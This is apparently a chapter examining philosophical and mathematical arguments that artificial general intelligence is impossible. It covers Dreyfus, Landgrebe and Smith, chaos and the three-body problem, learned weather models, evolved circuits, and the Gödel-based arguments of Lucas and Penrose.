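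Dreyfus pointed out that the planets don't solve equations as they go round the sun, although astronomers use equations to describe their orbits. Similarly, a cyclist stays upright by steering along a series of curves, and a physicist can give a formula for how sharp each curve must be at a given speed. The cyclist has probably never heard of the formula, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think that he was following it unconsciously.

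A laptop shows that the two kinds of description are different. It obeys the same laws of electricity whether it is running a chess program or a spreadsheet, and it still obeys them when it is broken. So you can't tell from those laws which program it is running, or whether it is running one at all. A review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books explained that even the word "digital" describes how a machine represents information, and does not mean that the machine jumps instantly from one physical state to another.

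Dreyfus was right that physical laws don't give anyone a program. In a later edition he went further, saying there is "every reason to doubt" that the brain processes physical inputs the way a digital program would. His evidence was that the brain seems to work like an analogue computer, which uses continuously varying quantities. Even if it does, a digital computer might produce the same behaviour in a different way.

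Dreyfus also argued from odd uses of language. If people are discussing promising young authors and somebody says "the idea is in the pen", the others understand, although an idea can't literally be inside a pen. He thought that a computer would need rules for breaking the ordinary rules while still making sense, and that speakers could then break those rules too. This is the traffic-light objection again, and Turing's answer still applies. Nobody can list every acceptable way to interpret a sentence, but what happens in a listener's brain may still follow laws.

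The laws of behaviour do not have to be rules about language either. Turing noted that a learning machine seems paradoxical, because it runs on fixed rules and yet its rules change. He explained that experience changes only temporary rules, while the machine's operating rules stay the same, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Congress can pass and repeal laws for years under the same constitution. The changes in how people talk that Landgrebe and Smith describe could likewise occur under fixed laws.

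### Simulating the brain's physics

A defender of AI can accept Dreyfus's distinction and propose simulating the physics of the brain instead, without any rules for processing information. Dreyfus anticipated this reply and granted most of it. He said that even if the brain worked like a strange computer made of salt solutions, someone who knew the composition of the solutions could in principle write down the equations, and a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve them.

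One of his two answers was that the computer would be processing the wrong information. A person who reads a warning sign thinks about the danger, while the simulation calculates with quantities such as the concentration of sodium in a cell. This is a good objection to the theory that the mind is a program, but it doesn't show that the simulation would fail to produce the right behaviour. If the simulation was accurate enough and engineers used its results to control a robot's arms and legs, the robot would keep away from the danger.

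The other answer was about how much computation a simulation would need. Dreyfus cited Hans Bremermann's claim that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. On that basis, a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process no more than 10⁹³ bits. If these calculations are correct, Dreyfus wrote, the laws of physics may prevent anyone from simulating a brain as a physical system.

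Whether they do depends on how much detail the simulation needs. No ordinary computer could simulate a whole brain exactly, because an exact description of even a few hundred quantum particles takes too many numbers. But suppose it is enough to model the connections between brain cells. If there are 10¹⁵ of them, near the top of the usual estimates, and the computer updates each a thousand times a second, it makes 10¹⁸ updates a second. Even if every update meant processing a million bits, the total would be far below Bremermann's limit for a single gram of matter, so the limit doesn't rule out a simulation at this level. Nobody knows whether that level of detail is enough, and someone would still have to find out how all the connections work.

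Turing had already argued that a good imitation doesn't have to be exact. He accepted that the nervous system is continuous, and that a small error in information about the size of an incoming nerve impulse could make a large difference to the size of the outgoing one. But he compared it to a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities. If asked for the value of pi, the analyser might print something close to 3.14, and a digital computer could not predict the exact answer. But the computer could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 55%, 19% and 6%, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

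Even Dreyfus wrote, in *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language*, that conversation with computers in ordinary language was "not in principle impossible", though he doubted that the techniques of the time would ever achieve it.

### What Turing could not show

If Turing is right, the failure to find laws of human behaviour does not show that there are none. This removes one argument that AGI is impossible, but it does not show that AGI is possible. The laws might exist but be uncomputable, or they might be computable but impossible for anyone to discover, as Turing meant the rules of his Manchester program to be for an outside observer.

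In his 1951 talk, Turing argued that a digital computer could imitate a brain, but only if calculation could in principle predict the brain's behaviour. He admitted that "we certainly do not know how any such calculation should be done", and that the physicist Arthur Eddington thought quantum mechanics made it impossible even in theory. Turing may have had some sympathy with Eddington. In an early essay he had rejected the idea that our actions are fixed in advance like eclipses, a comparison Kant had made, and his colleague Max Newman remembered him as convinced that the brain has a "roulette wheel" somewhere in it. Such a random element would prevent exact prediction, but a computer could have one too, or use a rule whose results only look random.

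In the same talk, he compared programming a computer to behave like a brain with writing a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island. The writer doesn't have enough paper and wouldn't know what to put on it. The paper stood for computer memory, which engineers have since made cheap and plentiful. His argument about undiscovered laws doesn't show how to write the program, and he didn't pretend that it did. In the 1950 paper, Turing wrote that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and that if he had, he wouldn't have taken such pains to point out the fallacies in opposing views.

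## Building systems that nobody can predict

Turing's Manchester program was unpredictable only to people who weren't allowed to read it. Saba goes further in his second objection to Landgrebe and Smith, recalling a remark by John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, that we can build systems we cannot understand. If McCarthy was right, engineers might build a mind even if nobody can model one.

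The objection challenges B1, the premise that emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. As Landgrebe and Smith state it, B1 is about the system to be copied, the human neurocognitive system. In a reply to their critics, they also say that engineers can make an artefact that meets given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts what the artefact will do. These requirements are separate, since the maker of a toy dog may be able to predict the toy perfectly and real dogs hardly at all. Saba's example concerns the artefact.

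### Programs you have to run

The example is a program in Lisp, a language McCarthy designed in the late 1950s. A Lisp program consists of lists of symbols and also operates on lists, so it can build a new list while running and then execute it as code. Saba argues that nobody can model such programs mathematically, because they can refer to themselves and so run into the halting problem, yet ordinary computers run them.

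He is right that people can build programs they can't predict, but self-modification has little to do with why they can't predict them. A program could add 1 to a total, then change its own instruction to "add 2", then to "add 3", and so on. It rewrites itself at every step, but we can still work out that the total after 100 steps is 5,050.

Some programs whose code never changes are much harder to predict. One starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and peaks at 9,232. A beginner can write this program in a few minutes, but nobody has proved that it stops for every starting number.

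Saba also goes too far when he says that nobody can model such programs. The text of a program is a complete description of what it does, and anyone can run it to see its first million steps. The halting problem only rules out a test that works for every program, and the answer for one program may still be easy to find.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, makes a related point with Conway's Game of Life. A live square on the grid survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and an empty square comes alive if it has exactly three. One pattern of five live squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. You couldn't guess this from the rules, and people found out by running the pattern.

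Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that any model a computer can run consists of basic computable functions, so it can only model a logic system, their term for a predictable system. Simon thinks this confuses what a model is made of with what it represents, like concluding that the Nile is made of paper because a map of it is. He then considers a stricter definition, under which an adequate model must give precise predictions without anyone running a complete simulation. Complex systems might well have no adequate models in that sense, but neither would some computer programs, so a system could be complex and still run on a computer.

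Landgrebe and Smith reply that the output in such examples only resembles that of a complex system. They say the same of ChatGPT and of Penrose tilings, patterns that never repeat exactly although simple rules generate them. Their reason is that nobody can use mathematics to build a model of a complex system. But their short argument was supposed to support that premise (B2), so they can't use it to defend the argument.

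### The three-body problem

One of Landgrebe and Smith's two examples of mathematical impossibility is an "analytical solution" of the n-body problem, meaning a general formula for how bodies move under one another's gravity. Féjoz (2014) notes in *The N-body problem* that by Newton's time people had solved the two-body case using elementary functions, such as sines and square roots, but that no similar solution exists for three or more bodies.

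One way to attack the problem is to look for quantities that stay constant during the motion, such as total energy. Each body has three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, so three bodies have 18. Each constant lets you calculate one of these numbers from the others, and mathematicians know ten constants. Henkel's *Sur la solution de Sundman du problème des trois corps* (2001) explains that they can remove two more unknowns by other means, which leaves 6n − 12 unknowns for n bodies. This solves the problem for two bodies, since no unknowns remain, but leaves six unknowns for three bodies.

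So people looked for more constants. In 1887 Heinrich Bruns proved that any constant that is an algebraic function of the positions and velocities depends only on the ten already known. In 1890 Henri Poincaré extended the result to a wider class of functions. According to Henkel, the theorems show only that certain algebraic methods are not enough to solve the three-body problem, though popular accounts often claim that Poincaré proved it insoluble. The theorems leave open a solution in the form of an infinite series.

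King Oscar II of Sweden had offered a prize for such a series to mark his sixtieth birthday. Poincaré won the prize without finding one. While the journal was printing his paper, he discovered a serious mistake in it. He had to pay more than 3,500 kronor for a second printing, although the prize was only 2,500. While correcting the mistake, he found the first known example of chaos.

Karl Sundman, a Finnish mathematician, found the series for three bodies in work he published between 1907 and 1912. He replaced time with a new variable, τ, chosen so that a collision between two of the bodies doesn't bring the calculation to a halt. Each coordinate is then a sum of the form

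a₀ + a₁τ + a₂τ² + a₃τ³ + ...

which gives the right answer for every moment, past or future, if you add up enough terms. The only condition is that the system has some overall rotation, which rules out all three bodies colliding at once. In 1991 Wang obtained a similar result for any number of bodies. Landgrebe and Smith's example is therefore correct only if "analytical" excludes series like these, and Henkel calls Sundman's series an analytical solution.

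Nobody uses Sundman's series solution to the three-body problem for navigation. According to *The three-body problem* (2015), finding the motion of one body for an insignificantly short time takes millions of terms. In 1930 David Beloriszky estimated that useful astronomical predictions would need at least 10⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ terms. *An Old Galactic Result* (2014) describes the problem as still considered open, although Sundman had solved it more than a century earlier.

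Meanwhile, astronomers had done very well with another series, by Anders Lindstedt. As *Some insights from total collapse* (2008) explains, a few of its terms work well, but Poincaré showed that the complete series usually diverges, so adding more terms never makes it settle on an answer. He didn't want to discourage anyone from using it, and called Lindstedt's method one of the best known.

A computer can approximate the bodies' motion without a general formula. It calculates how hard each body pulls on the others from their present positions, moves them all a short way, and repeats. Shorter steps reduce the error until rounding errors take over. Such calculations have also led to new mathematics. *Instabilities and chaos in the classical three-body and three-rotor problems* (2020) reports that Chris Moore discovered in 1993 that three bodies of equal mass can follow one another around a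 figure of eight. Alain Chenciner and Richard Montgomery later proved that this orbit exists. Simon points out that NASA has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home, and has hit another asteroid hard enough to change its course.

Bruns's theorem is still true, but it hindered nobody because it doesn't cover step-by-step calculation. A theorem about models of the brain could also be true without hindering anyone. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that planets are an easy case. Simon agrees that a set of planets has a fixed list of parts, whereas most complex systems keep exchanging parts with their surroundings. So NASA's success doesn't show that anyone can calculate what a brain will do, but it does show that anyone who claims this can never be done must rule out approximations as well as exact solutions.

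### A formula that does not help

It is also possible to have a perfect formula and still be unable to predict. The rule discussed earlier, which turns x into 4x(1 − x), is known as the logistic map. If you write the starting number as sin²θ, then

4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = sin²(2θ)

so each step just doubles the angle. After n steps the result is

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ)

You can calculate the millionth number without working out the ones before it. But errors still double at each step, so even if you know the starting number to one part in ten billion, the forecast is useless after about 33 steps.

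The long-run pattern has an exact formula too. For almost every starting number, the share of its time that the sequence spends below a level a is exactly

(2/π) arcsin √a

For example, the sequence spends about 13% of its time within a hundredth of 0 or 1, although those two strips cover only 2% of the range. A laptop that works with sixteen digits stops following the true sequence after fifty-odd steps, but over a million steps the distribution of its numbers still matches the formula almost exactly.

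AGI, like a model of hurricanes in general, has to reproduce a kind of behaviour, not predict a particular path. Simon makes the same point with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing. People made music with it anyway, and anyone who denies that it was music has to show that the missing nuances were essential. Likewise, he argues, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that whatever a computer leaves out is essential to intelligence.

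That seems right about the burden of proof. But the logistic map makes the distinction look easier than it is, because we know its rule and can run it, whereas nobody has such a rule for people.

### Turbulence and the weather

Landgrebe and Smith's favourite case of a system beyond mathematics is turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid. They say that two papers by Andrei Kolmogorov from 1941 raised hopes of understanding it, but that these hopes came to nothing. Kolmogorov predicted how much the speed of the fluid typically differs between two points, rather than where each eddy would go. He concluded that the difference grows as the cube root of the distance, so at eight times the distance, the speeds differ by about twice as much. Later experiments showed departures from his theory, especially for rare, violent fluctuations, but the cube-root rule is still a good approximation.

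There is still no complete theory of turbulence. Aircraft designers get by with approximations, wind tunnels and test flights.

Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith answered that the brain's blood vessels are full of it, and that the brain's electrical activity shares some of its characteristics. The claim about blood vessels is doubtful, because in healthy people most of the brain's vessels are too narrow for turbulence at normal speeds. A machine without blood also wouldn't have to copy turbulent blood flow. The electrical activity may matter more, but they would need to show that intelligent behaviour depends on its irregular details.

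The weather is turbulent and chaotic, and people forecast it every day. A conventional program divides the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres wide and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. It uses rough formulas to estimate the average effect of eddies smaller than a box. Because small errors grow, forecasters run the program dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 35 runs out of 50, they can give the chance of rain as 70%.

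In 1969 Edward Lorenz estimated that errors in the smallest details would spoil any forecast of a particular day's weather after two or three weeks, however good the program. Most later estimates are about two weeks. Beyond that, forecasters can still describe the kind of weather to expect, such as how often it snows in Oslo in January, even though they can't predict whether it will snow there on a particular day.

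Some of the best weather forecasts now come from programs that learned from about forty years of weather records, without being given the equations of the atmosphere. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that one such program, GenCast, beat the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures in forecasts of up to 15 days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model alongside its conventional one in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model that uses about 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional counterpart. NOAA found it better at forecasting the tracks of tropical storms but worse at forecasting their strength.

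These programs still depend on conventional physics-based models, which helped fill gaps in the records the programs learned from and usually supply the starting conditions for each forecast. The programs haven't overcome Lorenz's limit either.

They can also forecast well while getting the nature of the system wrong. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig made tiny changes to the starting conditions of a learned model called Pangu-Weather. In a conventional model, such changes grow very fast at first, as physicists believe they do in the real atmosphere, but in Pangu-Weather they didn't. Judging by Pangu-Weather alone, you would conclude that there is no two-week limit on predicting the weather.

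### Skills that nobody designed

Engineers build most neural networks without a theory of the skill they want the network to have. They choose a layout, a large set of examples and a way of measuring error, and leave the rest to training. Afterwards they can read all of the network's internal numbers, but they usually can't explain how the network does its job.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned clock-style addition, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. They found that it turned the numbers into angles and added them as rotations round a circle. Nobody had programmed it to use this method. The network added correctly before anyone knew how it did so, which shows that at least some systems can do what they were built to do before anyone has a theory of how they work.

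Landgrebe and Smith themselves discuss a similar example, AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They quote a paper in which Landgrebe wrote that designing such networks "is like alchemy", because engineers try out data and designs until something works. They add that AlphaFold does badly on protein families for which nobody has yet determined a structure, and that its designers deserve the credit for its success. Even if all this is true, the designers succeeded without a theory they could use to predict which design would work.

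In the same reply, they say that engineers need some way to test a machine, but that the test need not be mathematical. Their example is that no mathematical model describes how friction slows a car's tyres. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that engineers can build only what a mathematical model lets them predict. If tyre makers can rely on tests without a model, AI engineers can too.

Tests do give less assurance than a theory. A tyre will meet roughly the roads its makers had in mind, but a machine that copes with the whole human world will meet situations unlike anything in its tests. This is a good reason to be careful about where one puts such a machine to work. It doesn't show that nobody can build one. (Employers hire people on the strength of an interview and a couple of references.)

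Saba's objection therefore succeeds against the demand for a predictive model of the system being built. B1, which concerns the thing to be copied, is harder to refute. A network trained on human writing imitates some of what people do, even though its engineers had no theory of the writers. Landgrebe and Smith would say that the network *is* a mathematical model, a very long equation with billions of adjustable numbers, and that it captures only the regular patterns in the text.

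If Landgrebe and Smith count it as a model, B1 survives, but B2 becomes harder to defend because it has to rule out every model that training could produce, including those no mathematician would think to write down. Feynman and Heisenberg saw no way to model a complex system with pen and paper, but that doesn't rule out trained models. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to fall back on their argument that no sample of human behaviour is good enough to learn from.

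Simon makes a comparison with neural networks. Engineers build new ones all the time, even though they would have little hope of exactly copying somebody else's without knowing its internal numbers. A slightly stronger link between two units could change a few decisions and lead to very different behaviour later on.

### Machines that evolve

Natural selection produced human brains without a model of anything. In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings ask why engineers couldn't start a similar process. They accept Landgrebe and Smith's view that no digital computer will reproduce all of human intelligence, but think this limit applies to only one kind of machine.

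Schulz and Hastings imagine a civilisation of inorganic beings that learns to manufacture simple living cells. Some of the cells drift to Earth in frozen matter, multiply, and evolve into us. Schulz and Hastings count anything that evolved from an artefact as a machine, so in this story humans are machines and machines already rule the world. They consider the story highly improbable but not impossible. They also mention real research, including an experiment in which about 800,000 human nerve cells in a dish learned to play the computer game Pong.

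Landgrebe and Smith reply that a machine is a logic system that people plan and build for a purpose, even if it sometimes misbehaves. They say such a machine can't evolve, because its engineers gave it a constant *phase space*, meaning a fixed range of possible states. They add that even a device nobody has invented yet would be a logic system.

Both sides rely too much on the word "machine". We learn nothing about computers by calling humans machines because of where their ancestors came from. But an artefact that evolved intelligence would be just as intelligent even if Landgrebe and Smith refused to call it a machine.

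A fixed range of states is also less limiting than it sounds. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit to tell a low tone from a high one, using a chip whose connections he could rearrange by computer. He started with random arrangements, tested each on the chip, and bred new ones from the best. After a few thousand generations he had a working circuit that used fewer than half of the hundred cells available. Some of the cells had no wired connection to the rest, but the circuit worked less well when he disabled them, and he couldn't fully explain why.

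Thompson's phase space was fixed in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, since 1,800 binary digits determined each arrangement. It still contained about 10⁵⁴² arrangements, including one that he could never have designed. A computer doesn't need new kinds of part to deal with new kinds of thing, though Landgrebe and Smith might say that living things do better because they acquire such parts. For example, a phone made in 2015 can store a picture of something invented in 2025.

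Landgrebe and Smith also say that nobody could engineer an evolutionary process like the one that produced intelligent organisms, because nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works. Thompson got results without such a model, as did the farmers who bred wheat from wild grass. But their results were very modest compared with a brain, which took natural selection billions of years to produce. Schulz and Hastings say that the low odds and the long wait don't concern them. They don't need to address either to answer the claim that AGI is impossible, but anyone who hopes to build AGI this way would need a much faster search.

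## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Rapaport asked Landgrebe and Smith for a proof like the one for the halting problem. Logicians have proved a few similar results, including Gödel's theorem. Since 1961, some philosophers and physicists have tried to use that theorem to prove that no computer can match the human mind. The halting proof is the easiest to follow, and it leads to Gödel's.

### A program that cannot exist

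Suppose somebody writes a program called HALT. You give it the text of any program, together with an input for that program, and it always answers correctly whether the program will stop or run for ever. A program's text is just a string of symbols, so a program can also receive its own text as input, much as a word counter can count the words in its own code. The proof that HALT can't exist has four steps:

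1. Use HALT as a part of a second program, CONTRARY. CONTRARY takes the text of a program and has HALT determine what that program does when its input is its own text.
2. If HALT answers "stops", CONTRARY goes into an endless loop. If HALT answers "runs for ever", CONTRARY stops.
3. Now give CONTRARY its own text. HALT has to answer what CONTRARY will do with this input.
4. If the answer is "stops", CONTRARY runs for ever. If the answer is "runs for ever", CONTRARY stops. HALT is wrong either way.

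Anyone who had HALT could write CONTRARY in a few lines, so the assumption that HALT exists must be false. The proof assumes nothing about how HALT works, so "never" is justified here.

### From programs to proofs

Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, five years before Turing's work on halting, but the theorem is easier to derive from that later work. A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer can check any proof in it. A computer can also list everything the system proves by going through every string of symbols and keeping the valid proofs.

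Take one such system, S, and write a program called SEEKER that searches through the proofs in S for a proof of the statement "SEEKER never stops". If it finds one, it stops. (There is a standard trick for letting a program refer to its own text.)

Suppose SEEKER finds such a proof. Then it stops, and S can prove that it stops, because checking a finite calculation step by step takes only simple arithmetic. S would then prove both that SEEKER stops and that it never stops, which is a contradiction. So if S is consistent, SEEKER never stops, and S cannot prove that it never stops.

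Gödel's theorem applies to a formal system S if S is consistent, a program can list its theorems, and S is strong enough for the arithmetic of whole numbers. Any such system leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. You can add that statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will leave another true statement unproved.

The theorem requires all three conditions. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the one that would otherwise be unprovable. If every truth of arithmetic were an axiom, the system could prove them all, but no program could list the axioms. Koellner (2018) notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, which is possible because it lacks the arithmetic that the theorem requires.

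The reasoning about SEEKER also leads to Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Given the usual axioms of arithmetic, that reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside S, so S proves the statement "If S is consistent, SEEKER never stops". If S also proved its own consistency, it would prove that SEEKER never stops, which it can't do if it is consistent.

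### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that these theorems refute the idea that the mind is a machine. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Any machine that produces statements of arithmetic by definite rules corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the system is consistent and strong enough, there is a true statement that it cannot prove.
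3. A mathematician can see that this statement is true.
4. So the mathematician is not that machine.

The same reasoning applies to every other machine. Steps 1 and 2 are mathematics, at least if "machine" means something a Turing machine can imitate, but step 3 is an assumption about people.

Turing had already considered a similar objection in 1950. He replied that a person who caught out one machine would have beaten only that machine, and that another machine might be clever enough to answer. Lucas answered that he didn't need to beat every machine at once. He described a game in which an opponent first names a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then points to something that machine can't do. If he can always do so, no machine is a complete model of the mind. He is right that one difference would be enough, provided he can see each time that the statement the machine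 can't prove is true.

Lucas accepts that engineers may one day build a machine to imitate any particular piece of intelligent behaviour, and denies only that one machine could imitate all of it. He also allows that a complicated enough artefact might have a mind of its own, but says that it would then no longer count as a machine "within the meaning of the act". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas's argument succeeds, nobody can build a machine with the cognitive abilities of humans. But on Lucas's own account, somebody might build an artefact with those abilities that he would not count as a machine.

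### Can mathematicians know that they are consistent?

The main reply to Lucas is that the theorem is conditional. It shows that *if* S is consistent, SEEKER never stops, and a machine can prove this conditional statement as well as any mathematician. To outdo the machine, the mathematician also has to know that S is consistent. But S is supposed to capture all of the mathematician's reasoning, and nobody has shown that people can know that such a system is consistent.

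People can tell that some systems are consistent. The consistency of ordinary arithmetic, for example, follows from a stronger theory that also deals with sets of numbers, and the consistency of that theory follows from a stronger one still. But the task can be extremely hard. Koellner adds the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to the usual axioms of arithmetic. If the conjecture is false, a long enough calculation would reveal this, and the new system would contradict itself. If it is true, the system is consistent. Telling whether this system is consistent would therefore settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars.

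Lucas conceded that "at best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are". The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem would not apply. Lucas answered that our contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and that we withdraw them once we notice them. He added that an inconsistent system proves every statement, while sane people are not prepared to say just anything.

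This shows that people try to be consistent, not that they succeed. Gottlob Frege, an extremely careful logician, spent years building a system of logic from which he hoped to derive arithmetic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that its axioms led to a contradiction.

Lucas also claimed that a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them would still be subject to Gödel's theorem, but that isn't true of all such machines. One counterexample is a program that guesses whether other programs halt. It starts with the guess that every program runs forever, runs them all side by side, and withdraws its guess about a program when that program stops. Every guess changes at most once, and the final guess is always right. This doesn't contradict Turing, because you can never tell whether a guess is final. But the guesses that the program never withdraws are all true, and no consistent formal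 system could prove them all.

Putnam later argued that because mathematicians sometimes change their minds about what they have proved, a program that models them must also be able to revise its results. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later.

### Gödel's either-or

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas did. If some formal system proves exactly what human beings could ever prove, given unlimited time and paper, then there is a true statement about whole numbers that neither the system nor any human being can prove. So either no machine can match the human mind even in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, or both. Gödel called this a "mathematically established fact".

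Gödel himself believed that the human mind surpasses any finite machine. He thought people would be able to prove this once they had resolved the paradoxes about truth, such as "This sentence is false". But he didn't claim to have a proof, and he accepted that a machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist. If it did, people could never prove both that it was equal to their intuition and that everything it produced was correct.

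Koellner describes later work that makes this exact. In the 1980s William Reinhardt studied a set of axioms about truth, proof by machines and what an ideal mathematician can know. The axioms assume that the ideal mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner accepts these generous axioms because they make Lucas's task easier. Reinhardt proved that Gödel's either-or follows from the axioms, but that they are also consistent with the claim that the ideal mathematician is a Turing machine. Timothy Carlson then proved that they are even consistent with the ideal mathematician knowing that this claim is true.

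The ideal mathematician can know that some Turing machine matches their mathematical ability without knowing *which* one, just as you can be sure that one of the thousand tickets in a raffle will win without being sure of any particular ticket. Lucas's reasoning shows that nobody could identify a machine, know that it matched their own mathematical ability, and remain consistent, but it doesn't show that no such machine exists. These results don't make it more likely that the mind is a machine, but proving from Gödel's theorem that it isn't one would require stronger assumptions than Reinhardt's.

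*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), a survey of the debate, reports that most philosophers and logicians don't find the arguments fully convincing, though they disagree about exactly what is wrong with them.

### Penrose's two versions

The argument's best-known defender is the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose, who defends it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first concluded that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using a "knowably sound" algorithm, meaning one they could know never produces a falsehood. Koellner accepts this but points out that mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm that no one can know is sound.

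Putnam imagined a program for an ideal mathematician's brain that fills a book the size of the New York telephone directory. Someone could own a copy and still have no idea whether everything the program produces is correct.

In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) concedes that such an unfathomable algorithm and unsound human mathematical reasoning are both logically possible, but he finds both implausible. Our ancestors had no use for advanced set theory, so he thinks natural selection is unlikely to have given them a special algorithm for it and more likely to have favoured a general ability to understand things. That seems right, but a general ability might also be computable, and Penrose can't assume it isn't, because that is the point in dispute.

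He has a better answer for AI researchers. Even if a trained program is far too complicated to follow, its makers know the procedure that produced it and could in principle use it to write down the corresponding formal system. This answers the worry that nobody could specify the system, but it doesn't show that the system is consistent. Koellner's example takes only one extra axiom to write down, and nobody knows whether it is consistent.

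*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers noted that most people had ignored it, though he found it much more interesting than the first. In this argument, a mathematician considers a system F and reasons, "Suppose that F contains every method of proof open to human beings, or in short that I am F. Then F is sound, and it stays sound if I add the statement 'I am F' to it. The enlarged system therefore has a Gödel sentence that is true but that it cannot prove. Yet I have just worked out that this sentence is true if I am F, and the enlarged system ought to be able to prove anything I can work out from that assumption. This is a contradiction, so I am not F."

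The mathematician only supposes that F is sound and never claims to know it. Chalmers objected that the contradiction has another source, because any system of beliefs that includes certainty about its own soundness already leads to one. Penrose replied that no contradiction arises if the beliefs are only about whether particular programs ever stop. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, suspects that the reasoning still needs a notion of truth that applies even to statements about truth itself. Such a notion leads to paradoxes like "This sentence is false", so the premises would be inconsistent whether or not the mind is a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, agrees that the argument requires notions of truth and proof that apply to themselves. He constructs a system that allows them and finds that Gödel's either-or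 is also provable there.

The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman also reviewed the book, in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). In his reply, Penrose admitted several technical mistakes about Gödel's theorem but said that none of them affected his main argument.

### A law that no computer can follow

Penrose thinks that science can explain the mind, but that the brain obeys an undiscovered law of physics whose effects no computer could calculate. Pour-El and Richards had already used the wave equation to show that a law with uncomputable effects makes mathematical sense.

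Penrose looks for the non-computable law in a gap in quantum mechanics. Until it is measured, a quantum system can be in a *superposition*, a combination of several states, which changes smoothly according to an equation that computers can solve. When somebody measures the system, they find only one of the states, and standard quantum mechanics gives only the probability of each. Penrose believes that the change to a single state is a real physical event that happens whether or not anyone is looking. He thinks gravity causes it, because superposed arrangements of matter would bend space and time in different ways, and such a combination is unstable. He proposes that the resulting state depends on the unknown, non-computable law rather than on chance.

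Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that this happens in *microtubules*, protein tubes inside brain cells. Superpositions would extend over thousands of cells, and selecting one state would adjust many connections between cells at once.

Penrose acknowledges that the theory "has yet to be discovered", that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable are far from conclusive, and that explaining how a superposition could spread from one brain cell to the next is a fundamental problem. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too short to affect thinking, though Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions. In 2020 physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported that they had not detected the faint radiation implied by a related theory of Lajos Diósi's. That rules out the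 simplest form of Diósi's theory, but Penrose's version doesn't have to produce the radiation.

Direct observation couldn't settle whether a law is non-computable, since for any finite list of measurements, some program can produce it. Penrose compares this to the question of whether the world is deterministic. Physicists would have to find a theory, test it in other ways, and then prove mathematically that it is non-computable.

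A further problem comes from the argument that led Penrose to physics. He accepts that the same reasoning applies to machines more powerful than Turing machines. A Turing machine with an oracle for the halting problem has a new halting problem that it can't solve, and adding a second oracle for that problem creates another. He concludes that the missing physics must lie beyond a very long series of such devices. It seems more natural to conclude that something is wrong with the argument, because it would apparently count against any mechanism definite enough to describe, computable or not.

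Even if Penrose is right, the obstacle to AGI would be physical and would apply only to computers, not to devices that used the same new physics as brains.

### Undecidability and a theory of everything

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about the whole universe. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system with a finite list of axioms. By Gödel's theorem, if such a system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it cannot prove some truths. They say that these truths correspond to real physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, and that a complete theory therefore needs a further, non-algorithmic source of truth. Since any computer simulation is algorithmic, they conclude that the universe cannot be one.

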